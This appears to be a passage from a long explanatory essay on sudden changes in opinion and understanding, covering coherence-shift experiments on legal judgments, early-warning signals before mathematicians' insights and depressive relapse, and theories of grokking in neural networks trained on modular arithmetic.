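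The two stories differed in more than Smith's character. The bad Smith knew that Quest had stopped upgrading its products because it was working on new ones, so he had reason to think his message was misleading. His earlier messages had brought companies down, which makes it more plausible that this one did too. He could also expect it to cause the serious harm that the company rule mentions. After the crash, one of his companies offered to buy Quest's products at a very low price. A careful judge would take all of this into account.

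The students then decided a second case, about how large a bonus an Internet company owed its employees. One side compared the company to the local newspaper and the other to the local telephone company, and Holyoak and Simon varied which side used which. Students who had favoured the newspaper analogy in the first case tended to favour it again (r = 0.45). Smith's character also appeared to affect students' views on whether the employees or a new computer system deserved the credit for the company's profits (t = 2.01, just past the usual threshold for significance).

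That last effect is probably larger than the theory can explain. A t value of 2.01 with 64 students corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. In Holyoak and Simon's statistical model, the influence passes through six steps, from Smith's character to the credit for the profits, and its estimated total strength is 0.04. Most of the observed difference must therefore have come from chance or another causal path. The verdicts in the second case did not depend significantly on which story the students had read.

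### Reasonable inference as a rival explanation

People can change several opinions at once without any pressure towards coherence. Suppose a student thinks the investor Smith's message has a 70% chance of being false if Smith is malicious and a 30% chance if Smith is honest. If the student's confidence that Smith is malicious rises from 50% to 90%, the student's probability that the message is false should rise from 50% to 66%. The two opinions move together because one is evidence for the other, without any influence from the verdict.

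Holyoak and Simon tested an explanation of this kind, in which Smith's history affects his credibility and so changes several judgments directly. In their coherence model, his history directly affects only the judgment of his motive. That judgment affects the verdict, which then affects the other points. The coherence model fitted much better, scoring 0.98 on a standard index where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the best credibility model.

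But after seeing the data, the researchers added one connection to the coherence model, linking the judgments of whether the message was true and whether it caused the collapse. They did not add it to the credibility models. Without it, the coherence model scored 0.90, and its predictions also differed significantly from the data. It was still the better of the two, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also depends on treating each influence as running in one direction, although in the theory they run both ways.

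A change in wording complicates the evidence on the two analogies. Before the case, students rated whether messages on bulletin boards should be treated like items in newspapers. Afterwards, the statement added "and thus can give rise to a claim of libel", and the telephone statement ended with the opposite conclusion. In the first experiment, the correlation between ratings of the two analogies fell from +0.28 to −0.65, which Holyoak and Simon interpret as two independent comparisons coming into competition. Students who simply noticed that the new endings contradict each other would produce some of this change. The statements about regulating speech kept the same wording, and agreement with Quest's side on that issue correlated with the verdict at 0.42 before the case and 0.63 after it, a real but smaller change.

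A later set of experiments separates the two explanations better. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) used a legal case that depended on complicated facts. They varied the strength of the evidence in one study and the standard of proof in another, which changed how many people decided each way but not the pattern of coherence shifts. In a third study, the pattern was similar among people with different attitudes, and when participants changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match.

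Changing the standard of proof can help test whether verdicts influence judgments of the evidence, because the standard gives no information about what happened. Suppose people's ratings of the case against a defendant are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and they decide against the defendant when their rating is above a certain threshold. With a threshold of 5, those who decide against the defendant have an average rating of 7.5 and the rest average 2.5. With a threshold of 8, the averages are 9 and 4. So if reasoning ran only from evidence to verdict, a stricter standard should raise both averages. If the averages stay the same, that fits better with people adjusting their judgments of the evidence to match their verdict.

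The three studies do not settle whether a change in one item spreads to logically unrelated items, because the judgments concern facts of the same case and a juror may have good reasons to connect them. They do provide evidence that the verdict influences how people judge the arguments it is based on, which ordinary inference does not explain. Someone who draws a conclusion from six arguments and then uses it to strengthen those arguments counts the same evidence twice.

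### Attitudes during the Gulf War

The students in the lawsuit study had no settled views about Quest or Smith, but the Gulf War of 1991 let researchers study opinions that people already held. *A Coherence Model of Cognitive Consistency* (Holyoak, Spellman and Ullman, 1993) describes a survey of 129 students at the same university, taken during the first two days of the war and again two weeks later. Each time, support for the American military action correlated strongly with attitudes to pacifism, the legitimacy of the intervention, isolationism and Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq.

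When an individual student's support for the war changed, their other four attitudes tended to change consistently with it. Students who came to see Saddam Hussein more negatively also tended to become less favourable to pacifism, although a low opinion of one ruler logically implies nothing about violence in general. Comparing each student with themselves partly avoids Brandt and Morgan's objection to belief networks built from single surveys.

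The researchers used Co3 to simulate how an outside influence on one attitude, such as media reports, could spread to the others. Unlike the lawsuit, the war required no new links, because the attitudes were already correlated at the first survey. The simulation therefore represents a change in outside information followed by settling, as in the attitude network.

The study did not control what the students saw or heard, so it cannot show that one attitude changed first and moved the others. Two weeks of news about the war could have affected all five directly. For example, a student who had expected a disaster might have become more supportive of this war and less opposed to wars in general. The lawsuit experiments control the cause, but they use unfamiliar opinions rather than real ones.

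### Jumps, averages and duration

Along with Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's experiments on political attitudes, the lawsuit is the most direct evidence that a change in one part of a person's opinions spreads to others. Other researchers have since found similar shifts outside the law. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon et al., 2008) lists studies of analogies, the application of rules to ambiguous situations, social reasoning and judgments of fact. Most of these studies come from Simon, Holyoak and their collaborators, but people also change how much they trust a weather forecast to suit the answer they favour.

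None of this shows that anyone's opinions jumped. The students rated the arguments at most three times, so their views could have shifted a little with each paragraph they read. The averages in the table do not show two separate camps either. If the scores after the verdict followed a single bell curve centred on neutral, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the students were divided by the sign of their score, the two groups would average about +1.5 and −1.5, close to the actual averages. The confidence ratings are better evidence that few students were near neutral, since few reported doubt. But the students had to choose a side, and the instructions asked them to play an up-and-coming wise judge, who might be expected to sound sure.

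Students who read the same case reached different verdicts, but they had started with different opinions about regulating the Internet, so part of the split may reflect different starting information. Finding two stable patterns of opinion under the same conditions would be a stronger result than finding two verdicts.

Holyoak and Simon did not measure how long the new opinions lasted. The title of a paper by Simon and colleagues indicates that they treat the shifts that accompany a choice as temporary. Such shifts would fade if reading a case creates links that matter only while the person is thinking about it. By contrast, an attitude toward a war or a political party has links that the person has used for years.

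An experiment could test for hysteresis by retracting the story that shifted the students' opinions. After the verdict, the researchers would tell the students who had read about the bad Smith that the convictions were another man's, and then ask for the ratings again. If the ratings returned to where they would have been without the story, that would be evidence against hysteresis. If the students still saw the Internet as similar to a newspaper and the message as false, the story would have left them in a different stable state.

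## Mathematical insights and reported life changes: measuring suddenness

People often remember a change of mind as a single moment. A convert can name the day she found her faith, and a mathematician can name the moment she saw how a proof worked. A jump between two stable states would leave such a memory, but so could a change that took months. To tell the two apart, researchers need measurements taken during the change.

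### A survey of life changes

In *Critical transitions in belief and identity*, Marghetis, Changaran Kumarath and Schille-Hudson (2022) asked people about sudden transformations in morality, aesthetics, mathematical or scientific belief, religion, politics, social life and mental health. They report that these were surprisingly widespread, and that larger ones were associated with changes in people's social networks and in the dissonance among their beliefs. They therefore suggest that new friends or challenging beliefs can set off large personal changes.

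The survey appears to have been published only as a one-paragraph abstract, without the number of respondents, any percentages or the wording of the questions. The abstract supports the limited conclusion that ordinary people report sudden changes, as famous converts and scientists do. How many people report one depends on the wording, because a question about sudden changes invites people to describe any important change as sudden.

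The life change could also affect friendships, since someone who leaves a church often loses friends there and finds new ones elsewhere. The finding about dissonance fits the network models, but it may depend on what people remember of their earlier beliefs. Holyoak and Simon's students misremembered their own ratings after half an hour.

### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, avoided relying on memory by filming people as they made discoveries. Six PhD-level mathematicians worked alone at blackboards in their own departments, thinking aloud. Each tried to prove two conjectures from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest so hard that the median score in most years is 0 or 1 out of 120. The 12 sessions lasted about four hours in total.

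One researcher, who did not know the hypothesis about insight, marked every shift of attention between items on the board, such as from an equation to a diagram. A second researcher marked each moment when a mathematician voiced an insight, for example with "Oh I see!", and found 24, about one every ten minutes.

The researchers expected the mathematicians' behaviour to become less predictable before an insight. They measured this by the surprisal of each shift,

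surprisal = −log₂ P

where P is the probability of the shift, estimated from the previous 60 seconds. A shift with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. For example, one mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. From there she usually turned to a nearby list of numbers, a move with an average surprisal of 1.2. About 30 seconds before an insight, she turned instead to a triangle on the opposite side of the board, with a surprisal of 3.16.

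Average surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.25 just after it, compared with 1.07 at other times. It began to rise more than two minutes before the insight. To check whether the rise was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the shifts within each session 500 times. The real rise was larger than expected from the shuffled data, both before the insight (p = 0.03) and after it (p < 0.01).

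The effect is small. An average surprisal of 1.07 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.48, and 1.23 bits to about 0.43, so a typical move before an insight was only slightly less expected than usual. The averages also don't show how often a mathematician became less predictable and no insight followed, which anyone using surprisal to predict insights would need to know.

It is also unclear where the unpredictability comes from. Tabatabaeian and colleagues acknowledge that a frustrated mathematician may deliberately look for new connections, or that moving around the board may itself produce the idea. In *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, published by Scientific American, the physicist Cristopher Moore said he would like to see the method combined with interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking. The timing of the insights is uncertain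 too, because the researchers dated each one by what the mathematician said. Someone who saw a connection a minute before exclaiming would already have been making unusual moves because of it.

### Why fluctuations grow near a tipping point

The study's prediction comes from work on early-warning signals, which are changes in a system's fluctuations that appear as its current state loses stability. In van der Maas's picture of a ball in a valley, the valley becomes shallower as the tipping point approaches. The ball then takes longer to roll back after a small knock, so the effects of successive knocks add up. Its movements become larger, which raises the variance, and last longer, which raises the autocorrelation (the correlation between one measurement and the next). This slower recovery is called critical slowing down and is also one of the catastrophe flags.

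Tabatabaeian and colleagues illustrate it with a model adapted from ecology. Understanding, U, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (complete understanding) and changes at the rate

dU/dt = γ(1 − U)² / (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

plus random noise. The first term is the drive to find new ideas, with strength γ. The second is the pull back towards the first idea. The table gives the stable state of confusion at four values of γ, calculated from the equation, with time in the model's own units.

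| Drive to find new ideas, γ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding at rest, U | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Time for a small disturbance to halve | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Correlation between values one time unit apart | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Just above γ = 0.26, the state of confusion disappears and understanding jumps to about 0.96. Between γ = 0.25 and 0.26, understanding changes little, but recovery becomes five times slower. A simulated mathematician's moves also became less predictable as γ approached this point.

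However, slower recovery from disturbances does not prove that a jump is coming. In the cusp model, an attitude with b = −0.1 has only one stable state at any level of information. As information rises from −1 to 1, the attitude moves smoothly from −0.97 to +0.97, yet it recovers from a disturbance 29 times more slowly at the midpoint than at either end. A jump can also happen without any slowing beforehand, because a large enough shock, such as a bereavement, can push an attitude out of a very stable state.

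### Tests on depression

Psychologists have tested early-warning signals most thoroughly on depression, because patients can rate their mood several times a day for months. Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning*, concluded that their results supported the idea of alternative stable moods separated by tipping points. Bos and De Jonge (2014), in *“Critical slowing down in depression” is a great idea*, objected that they had generalized from group-level findings. People whose moods always change slowly might be more prone to depression all their lives, without being near a tipping point during the study.

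*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* describes a much-studied patient who rated his mental states ten times a day for almost eight months while tapering off antidepressants, and who relapsed on day 127. Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, found slowing down before the relapse. But one relapse is not enough to estimate how often such signals appear without a relapse following.

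A larger test produced many misses. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants. They rated their emotions five times a day for four months, an average of 524 ratings each. Warning signals preceded a recurrence in only 32.9% of participants. The signals were still informative, since people who relapsed had on average more than three times as many significant signals as people who stayed well.

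Variance increased more in people who relapsed, but autocorrelation did not. Critical slowing down should increase both. If life becomes more eventful, mood varies more but doesn't recover more slowly, so only variance increases. A gradual decline could have the same effect, because people who feel well answer near the bottom of a low-mood scale, where there is little room for variation, and their answers can spread out as their mood worsens.

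A simpler warning sign may work better. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, researchers looked for a rise in the level of restlessness, a sign that doesn't depend on any theory of tipping points. They detected a rise in 15 of the 22 people who relapsed and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well. Three quarters of the alarms were correct, partly because more than half of this sample relapsed. With the same error rates in a group where one person in ten relapses, only about 22% of alarms would be correct.

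Fluctuations are not much help in predicting the direction of a change either. The review *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* cites studies in which larger fluctuations came before sudden improvements in depression and others in which they came before sudden setbacks. According to the review, there are too few studies to draw firm conclusions.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

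Suppose a woman's religious conviction falls from 100 to 0 over 20 months, by 5 points a month, and she calls herself religious while it is above 50. A researcher who asks her once a year whether she is religious hears "yes" and then "no". Years later, she remembers the Sunday in the eleventh month when she stopped going to church, and says she lost her faith that day. Both her yearly answers and her later account make a gradual change look sudden.

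She remembers a change that took 20 months as if it happened in a day. She is most likely to remember the event that changed her life, since most of the smaller doubts had no visible consequences. Researchers can correct this error by questioning people often while the change is happening, but not by surveying them afterward.

The yes-or-no question also creates a threshold. People cross similar thresholds when they join a party or tell their family about a decision, and they may become aware of some changes in themselves only after a long build-up. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes a proposal that an insight comes from an unconscious process that suddenly becomes conscious. Some neural networks likewise make hidden progress on a task long before their accuracy improves.

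Finally, sparse measurements make a gradual change look sudden. Asking the woman to rate her conviction from 0 to 100 would remove the threshold, but yearly ratings would still show a fall from 100 to 40 with no ratings in between. They would also miss any slowing down in recovery. Suppose a low mood used to halve in 6 hours and now takes 24. The correlation between ratings three hours apart then rises from 0.71 to 0.92, but the correlation between weekly ratings stays below 0.01.

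Smit, Snippe and colleagues (2022), in *Transitions in depression*, compared people's descriptions of a change with frequent measurements. They followed 56 people during and after the final stages of coming off antidepressants, with weekly questionnaires for six months and five mood ratings a day for four months. Depressive symptoms returned in 33 people. They counted a return as sudden on the scores if the questionnaire score rose by more than 8.5 points within a week. Raters also judged from comments and interviews whether the person had described the return as sudden. By both standards, 10 returns were sudden and 14 were gradual. In the other nine cases, the scores jumped but the raters found no description of a sudden change.

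Nobody whose scores changed gradually described the change as sudden. This suggests that people do not generally exaggerate suddenness when researchers question them as events happen. However, the raters relied mainly on comments made at the time, so the study provides little evidence about what people remember years later. There may also have been more than nine disagreements, because the researchers had already counted a jump in the scores as gradual if the person rated it as gradual.

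In the mood ratings, 23 of the same 56 people had only sudden increases in low mood, seven had only gradual ones, 17 had both and nine had neither. Sometimes the weekly scores jumped while daily mood changed gradually, or the reverse. Whether a change counts as sudden can therefore depend on what researchers measure and how often.

In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people the concept of a geodesic, which extends the idea of a straight line to curved surfaces. Thirty-four of them reported a "eureka" experience, and these reports were related to how well people learned the concept and applied it to new surfaces. This is evidence that the feeling accompanies real learning, but not that learners moved between two stable states.

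### Raising and lowering the pressure

A stronger test would follow one person closely while researchers raise the pressure on an opinion in small steps and then lower it. The opinion could be about an invented company, so that nobody leaves the study with a false belief about a real one. Each day the person would read slightly more favourable news about the company and rate the company on several graded scales. After some weeks the news would become less favourable in the same steps. The person would then repeat the cycle, and other participants would go through it more slowly.

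| Explanation of the change | Switching points going up and down | Slower steps | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep but smooth response | The same | No difference | Like the first |
| Slow reaction to the news | Different | The gap closes | Like the first |
| Jumps between two stable states | Different | The gap narrows, but two separate levels remain | Like the first |
| Learning that changes the links | Different, or no return | The gap may remain | Different switching points |

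The third row needs the most care, because chance flips also narrow the gap in a small network when the steps are slower. Researchers should therefore hold the news constant at a level between the two switching points. If the person has two stable states, the ratings will stay near one of two levels, depending on whether the news had been improving or getting worse, and occasionally switch between them. Researchers could then introduce a single contrary report as a small disturbance and time how long the ratings take to return. This would measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations.

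Asking people questions every day could distort the result. In the attitude network, the extra attention this causes makes an opinion harder to change. People may also repeat yesterday's answer to appear consistent, which would look like hysteresis. Varying the questions, or having people bet small sums on the company, would reduce that risk.

None of the studies of insight, life changes or depression described here raised and then lowered the pressure. Coming off antidepressants is a gradual change in one direction. Some patients restart their medication, but they do so because they are already ill, so the researchers don't control the timing. Such a test may be impossible for insights, because a real mathematician who has found a proof remembers it, however weak the drive to find new ideas becomes. In the equation for understanding, by contrast, a mathematician returns to confusion once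 γ falls below about 0.18 (Tabatabaeian and colleagues put the lower limit at 0.1, but the equation gives the higher figure).

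## Modular addition: a neural network that generalizes late

Researchers can stop a neural network's training at any moment, save a copy, examine its parts, and resume training from it under different conditions. Nobody can do this with a mathematician's mind a minute before an insight, so researchers know much more about one kind of abrupt change in small networks than about any abrupt change in a person.

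### How training works

A neural network passes numbers from unit to unit along links, and the strength of each link is called its weight. A network that does arithmetic takes in two numbers and gives every possible answer a score, which is converted to a probability. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on a set of training examples and calculates the loss, which is high when the right answers get low probabilities. For example, the loss is 4.73 per example if the network spreads the probability evenly over 113 possible answers, and 0.69 if it gives the right answer a probability of one half. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called a step, and one pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

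The researchers set aside other examples for testing and never train the network on them. A network can reach 100% on its training examples by memorizing them, as a pupil can memorize a multiplication table, so only the test shows whether it has learned a general method.

Many researchers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, commonly by 0.1%. At that rate, a weight falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps unless the training examples keep pushing it up.

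Training lowers the loss, which corresponds to the energy in the attitude network. But the loss is a function of the neural network's weights rather than of a set of beliefs.

### A thousandfold delay

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on tables of equations with some entries missing. Its best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. One divided by two is then 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

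Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect only after almost a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

The rise took hundreds of thousands of steps, so it was sudden only relative to the whole run. It looks steep partly because graphs of grokking often use a logarithmic time axis, which gives the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps the same width as the interval from 100 to 1,000.

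The delay grows as the training set shrinks. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait about six times as long. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training. On one of the operations, the network never generalized, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

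### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes once it has generalized. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

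The network adds by rotating. On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2 because a turn of 270° followed by a turn of 150° ends where a turn of 60° ends. The wrapping around takes care of itself. The network does the same on a dial with 113 positions:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, w × a, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two angles with the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
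3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c and takes the cosine, cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is right.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, which become the score of c.

Step 4 is necessary because a single frequency barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.40.

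Several checks support this interpretation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency.

### Progress that the test does not show

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished method, they looked for its beginnings in the stored copies of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the scores, so it measures how well the rotation method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memory alone. The table lists the three phases they found.

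| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | low | low |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss (rotation only) | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss (memory only) | falls | rises | levels off |
| Size of the weights | | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one method. For 8,000 epochs, the rotation circuit grew and the network came to depend on it for the training examples, but the test results hardly changed. They improved suddenly afterwards, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers.

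The memorized part hides the progress because it also produces wrong scores for unseen sums. Suppose the rotation circuit adds 4 points to the right answer and the memorized part adds 6 to a wrong one. The network answers wrongly, as it would without the rotation circuit. Restricted loss is calculated after removing the memorized part's 6 points, so it reflects the 4 points from the rotation circuit.

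These measures are seriously limited as warnings because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they say they cannot predict when the change will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network.

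### Jumps that come from the scoring

Accuracy scores each answer as either right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look sudden. This point became important in a related debate about model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of score, a position that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls the mirage hypothesis.

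To check the argument, suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong digits | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If only fully correct answers count, the model's score stays near zero until it gets about four digits in five right, then rises steeply, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily throughout. In the earlier example, a yes-or-no question about religious conviction makes a gradual loss of faith look sudden in the same way.

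Other researchers replied that graded scores do not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice examinations using the probability the model gave to the right choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of all the probabilities. Both scores improved markedly once the model's training loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that graded scores smooth some jumps but that others remain, including cases where networks trained from different random starts split into two groups. This split is the more interesting finding here because it suggests two stable states.

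The choice of score does not fully explain grokking either. Test loss is a graded score, yet in Nanda and colleagues' network it stayed high while the circuit formed and then dropped suddenly. The network's answers therefore did change fairly abruptly, although the circuit behind them had grown gradually.

### Why the general method wins

Neither method makes mistakes on the training examples, so it is not obvious why training should replace one with the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the replacement to the size of the weights each method needs. The loss can still fall if the right answers get higher scores, but higher scores need larger weights, and weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit that produces high scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient, therefore ends up stronger than one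 that needs large weights.

In their account, grokking requires both a circuit that memorizes and a circuit that generalizes, and the generalizing circuit must be more efficient but slower to develop. They reproduced the delay in generalization in a minimal simulation where both circuits were built in and training changed only their strengths. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they made both circuits equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

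Memorizing takes more resources as the number of examples grows, while the rotation method takes the same amount for any number of sums. Suppose that storing an example takes 1 unit and the rotation method takes 1,000. Memorizing then takes less with 400 training examples, but the rotation method takes less with the 3,830 that Nanda and colleagues used. The two methods take equal resources at a critical data size, which is 1,000 examples in this case.

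Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's weights must be to memorize answers and to compute them by rotation. They trained some networks on random answers, which have no pattern to find, so these networks could only memorize. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on rotation needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

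The theory's weakest point is its dependence on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or some similar pressure, but the network in Power and colleagues' well-known division example generalized without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training also tends towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

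### Losing the general method

The theory predicts that a network that has already generalized should lose the general method if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table until they were perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. Test accuracy fell, in some cases almost to zero, while accuracy on the remaining examples stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so new material did not cause the forgetting.

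The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay should not change the data size at which a network loses the general method, because it determines how strongly training favors the more efficient method, not which method is more efficient. Networks trained with different strengths did lose the general method at the same data size. The effect also appeared on other tasks. A theory that predicts a strange result before anyone has observed it deserves more confidence than one fitted to known results, and few models of attitudes have passed such a test.

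Ungrokking resembles losing a good opinion of someone after repeated bad meetings, which is a reason to look for hysteresis. Varma and colleagues report one comparison that suggests it. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized still had about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Between these sizes, a network's accuracy seems to depend on its history.

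The comparison does not establish two stable states, though, because the networks that started from scratch may not have finished learning. One of them, trained on 1,532 examples, reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues expect that many others would also have improved with more time. In that case, the gap would reflect slow learning rather than hysteresis.

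On the other hand, when trained on the same amount of data, networks that started from the general method always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The randomly initialized networks had therefore failed to reach a better state that existed, as they would if they were stuck in a metastable state. But a slow descent with no barrier would look the same until it ended.

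Among networks with weights of similar size, the test accuracy that remained after ungrokking also changed smoothly with the number of examples. This suggests the two circuits share the network in changing proportions. Varma and colleagues' theory allows for this, and also for one circuit taking over completely. Researchers could distinguish these cases by removing and returning examples in small steps, as in the test suggested for opinions. A stored copy of the network would let them repeat the experiment from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with people.

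### Theories with a phase transition

Boiling is a first-order phase transition. Water and vapour each form a valley in the energy landscape, and the transition happens when the vapour valley becomes as deep as the water valley. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, showed mathematically that two types of simple network behave like this. They tracked how closely each unit's weights match the rule behind the data. With little data or a lot of noise, the only valley is where the weights don't match the rule. As the amount of data grows, valleys with a strong match appear, and at a critical point they are as deep as the first.

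The network as a whole changes gradually at that point, even though each unit is in one of two states. Rubin and colleagues found a mixed phase, comparable to a container with both vapour and droplets, in which some units match the rule and others do not. With more data, the share of matching units grows until all of them match. For modular addition, they calculated that the network's error shrinks by about 30% across the mixed phase.

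This theory describes networks that have trained long enough to stop changing. Its control parameter is the amount of data, the noise or the network size, not the training time. The approximation that makes the equations solvable also removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory can therefore explain why one state replaces another, but not why a network with fixed data generalizes only after 10,000 epochs.

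Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, add the waiting time. In their account, the network sits in a valley that is not the deepest, and random fluctuations in training eventually push it over the barrier. The fluctuations arise because each step usually uses only a small batch of the examples. The average waiting time τ should follow

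ln τ = constant + barrier × (batch size / learning rate)

where the learning rate is the size of each step. The same kind of law governs the chance flips in the ten-element attitude network.

They tested this on linear networks, which are simple enough to calculate exactly. A network that started from random weights reached the best state in about 10 epochs. One that they placed in the shallower valley stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. Waiting times at different learning rates followed the formula closely (R² = 0.991).

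The experiment shows that a trap can produce a long delay that ends suddenly, but the researchers built the trap themselves. Linear networks also cannot memorize answers, although Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced a gap between training and test error by using only 25 training examples. A more direct objection for modular addition is that networks generalized late even without batch noise to push them over a barrier. Nanda and colleagues, and Varma and colleagues, found this when they used all the training examples at every step. Nanda and colleagues' measures also changed throughout the delay, whereas a trapped network would have changed little.

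### Testing for a true transition

In physics, a true phase transition must become sharper without limit as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus as the size of the system and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. For each combination of the two, they trained 50 networks and measured how strongly the networks' internal activity was concentrated in five main directions.

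The change sharpened as the modulus grew, and curves for different moduli crossed near the same share, about 0.4. The variation between networks at the transition kept growing with the modulus instead of levelling off, which is evidence against a merely smooth change. The evidence on the type of transition is contradictory. One statistic indicated a first-order transition at the two largest moduli, but the 50 networks did not form two separate groups near the boundary, as they should if two states coexisted. Bi and colleagues leave the question open.

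The boundary at 0.4 may also depend on training time. Bi and colleagues' networks trained for at most 40,000 steps, and the time needed to generalize grows quickly as the training data shrink. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, 12% of its addition table, and it generalized completely after about 18 million epochs. The two designs differ, but this suggests that the boundary partly reflects how much data a network needs to generalize within the training time allowed.

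### Delay without a barrier

Several explanations of late generalization require only one valley in the loss and a slow path to its bottom. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compares training and test loss at different weight sizes. Training loss is low for all weights above a certain size, which gives an L-shaped curve, while test loss is low only in a middle range, which gives a U-shaped curve. A network that starts with very large weights soon fits the training examples, but it generalizes only when weight decay has shrunk the weights to the middle range.

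If the weights start at eight times the right size and shrink by 0.1% per step, they reach the right size in about 2,100 steps. With half the weight decay, this takes twice as long. In this calculation the weights shrink smoothly, and test accuracy rises late because they start far from the right size. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) takes a similar approach and derives upper and lower limits for the delay.

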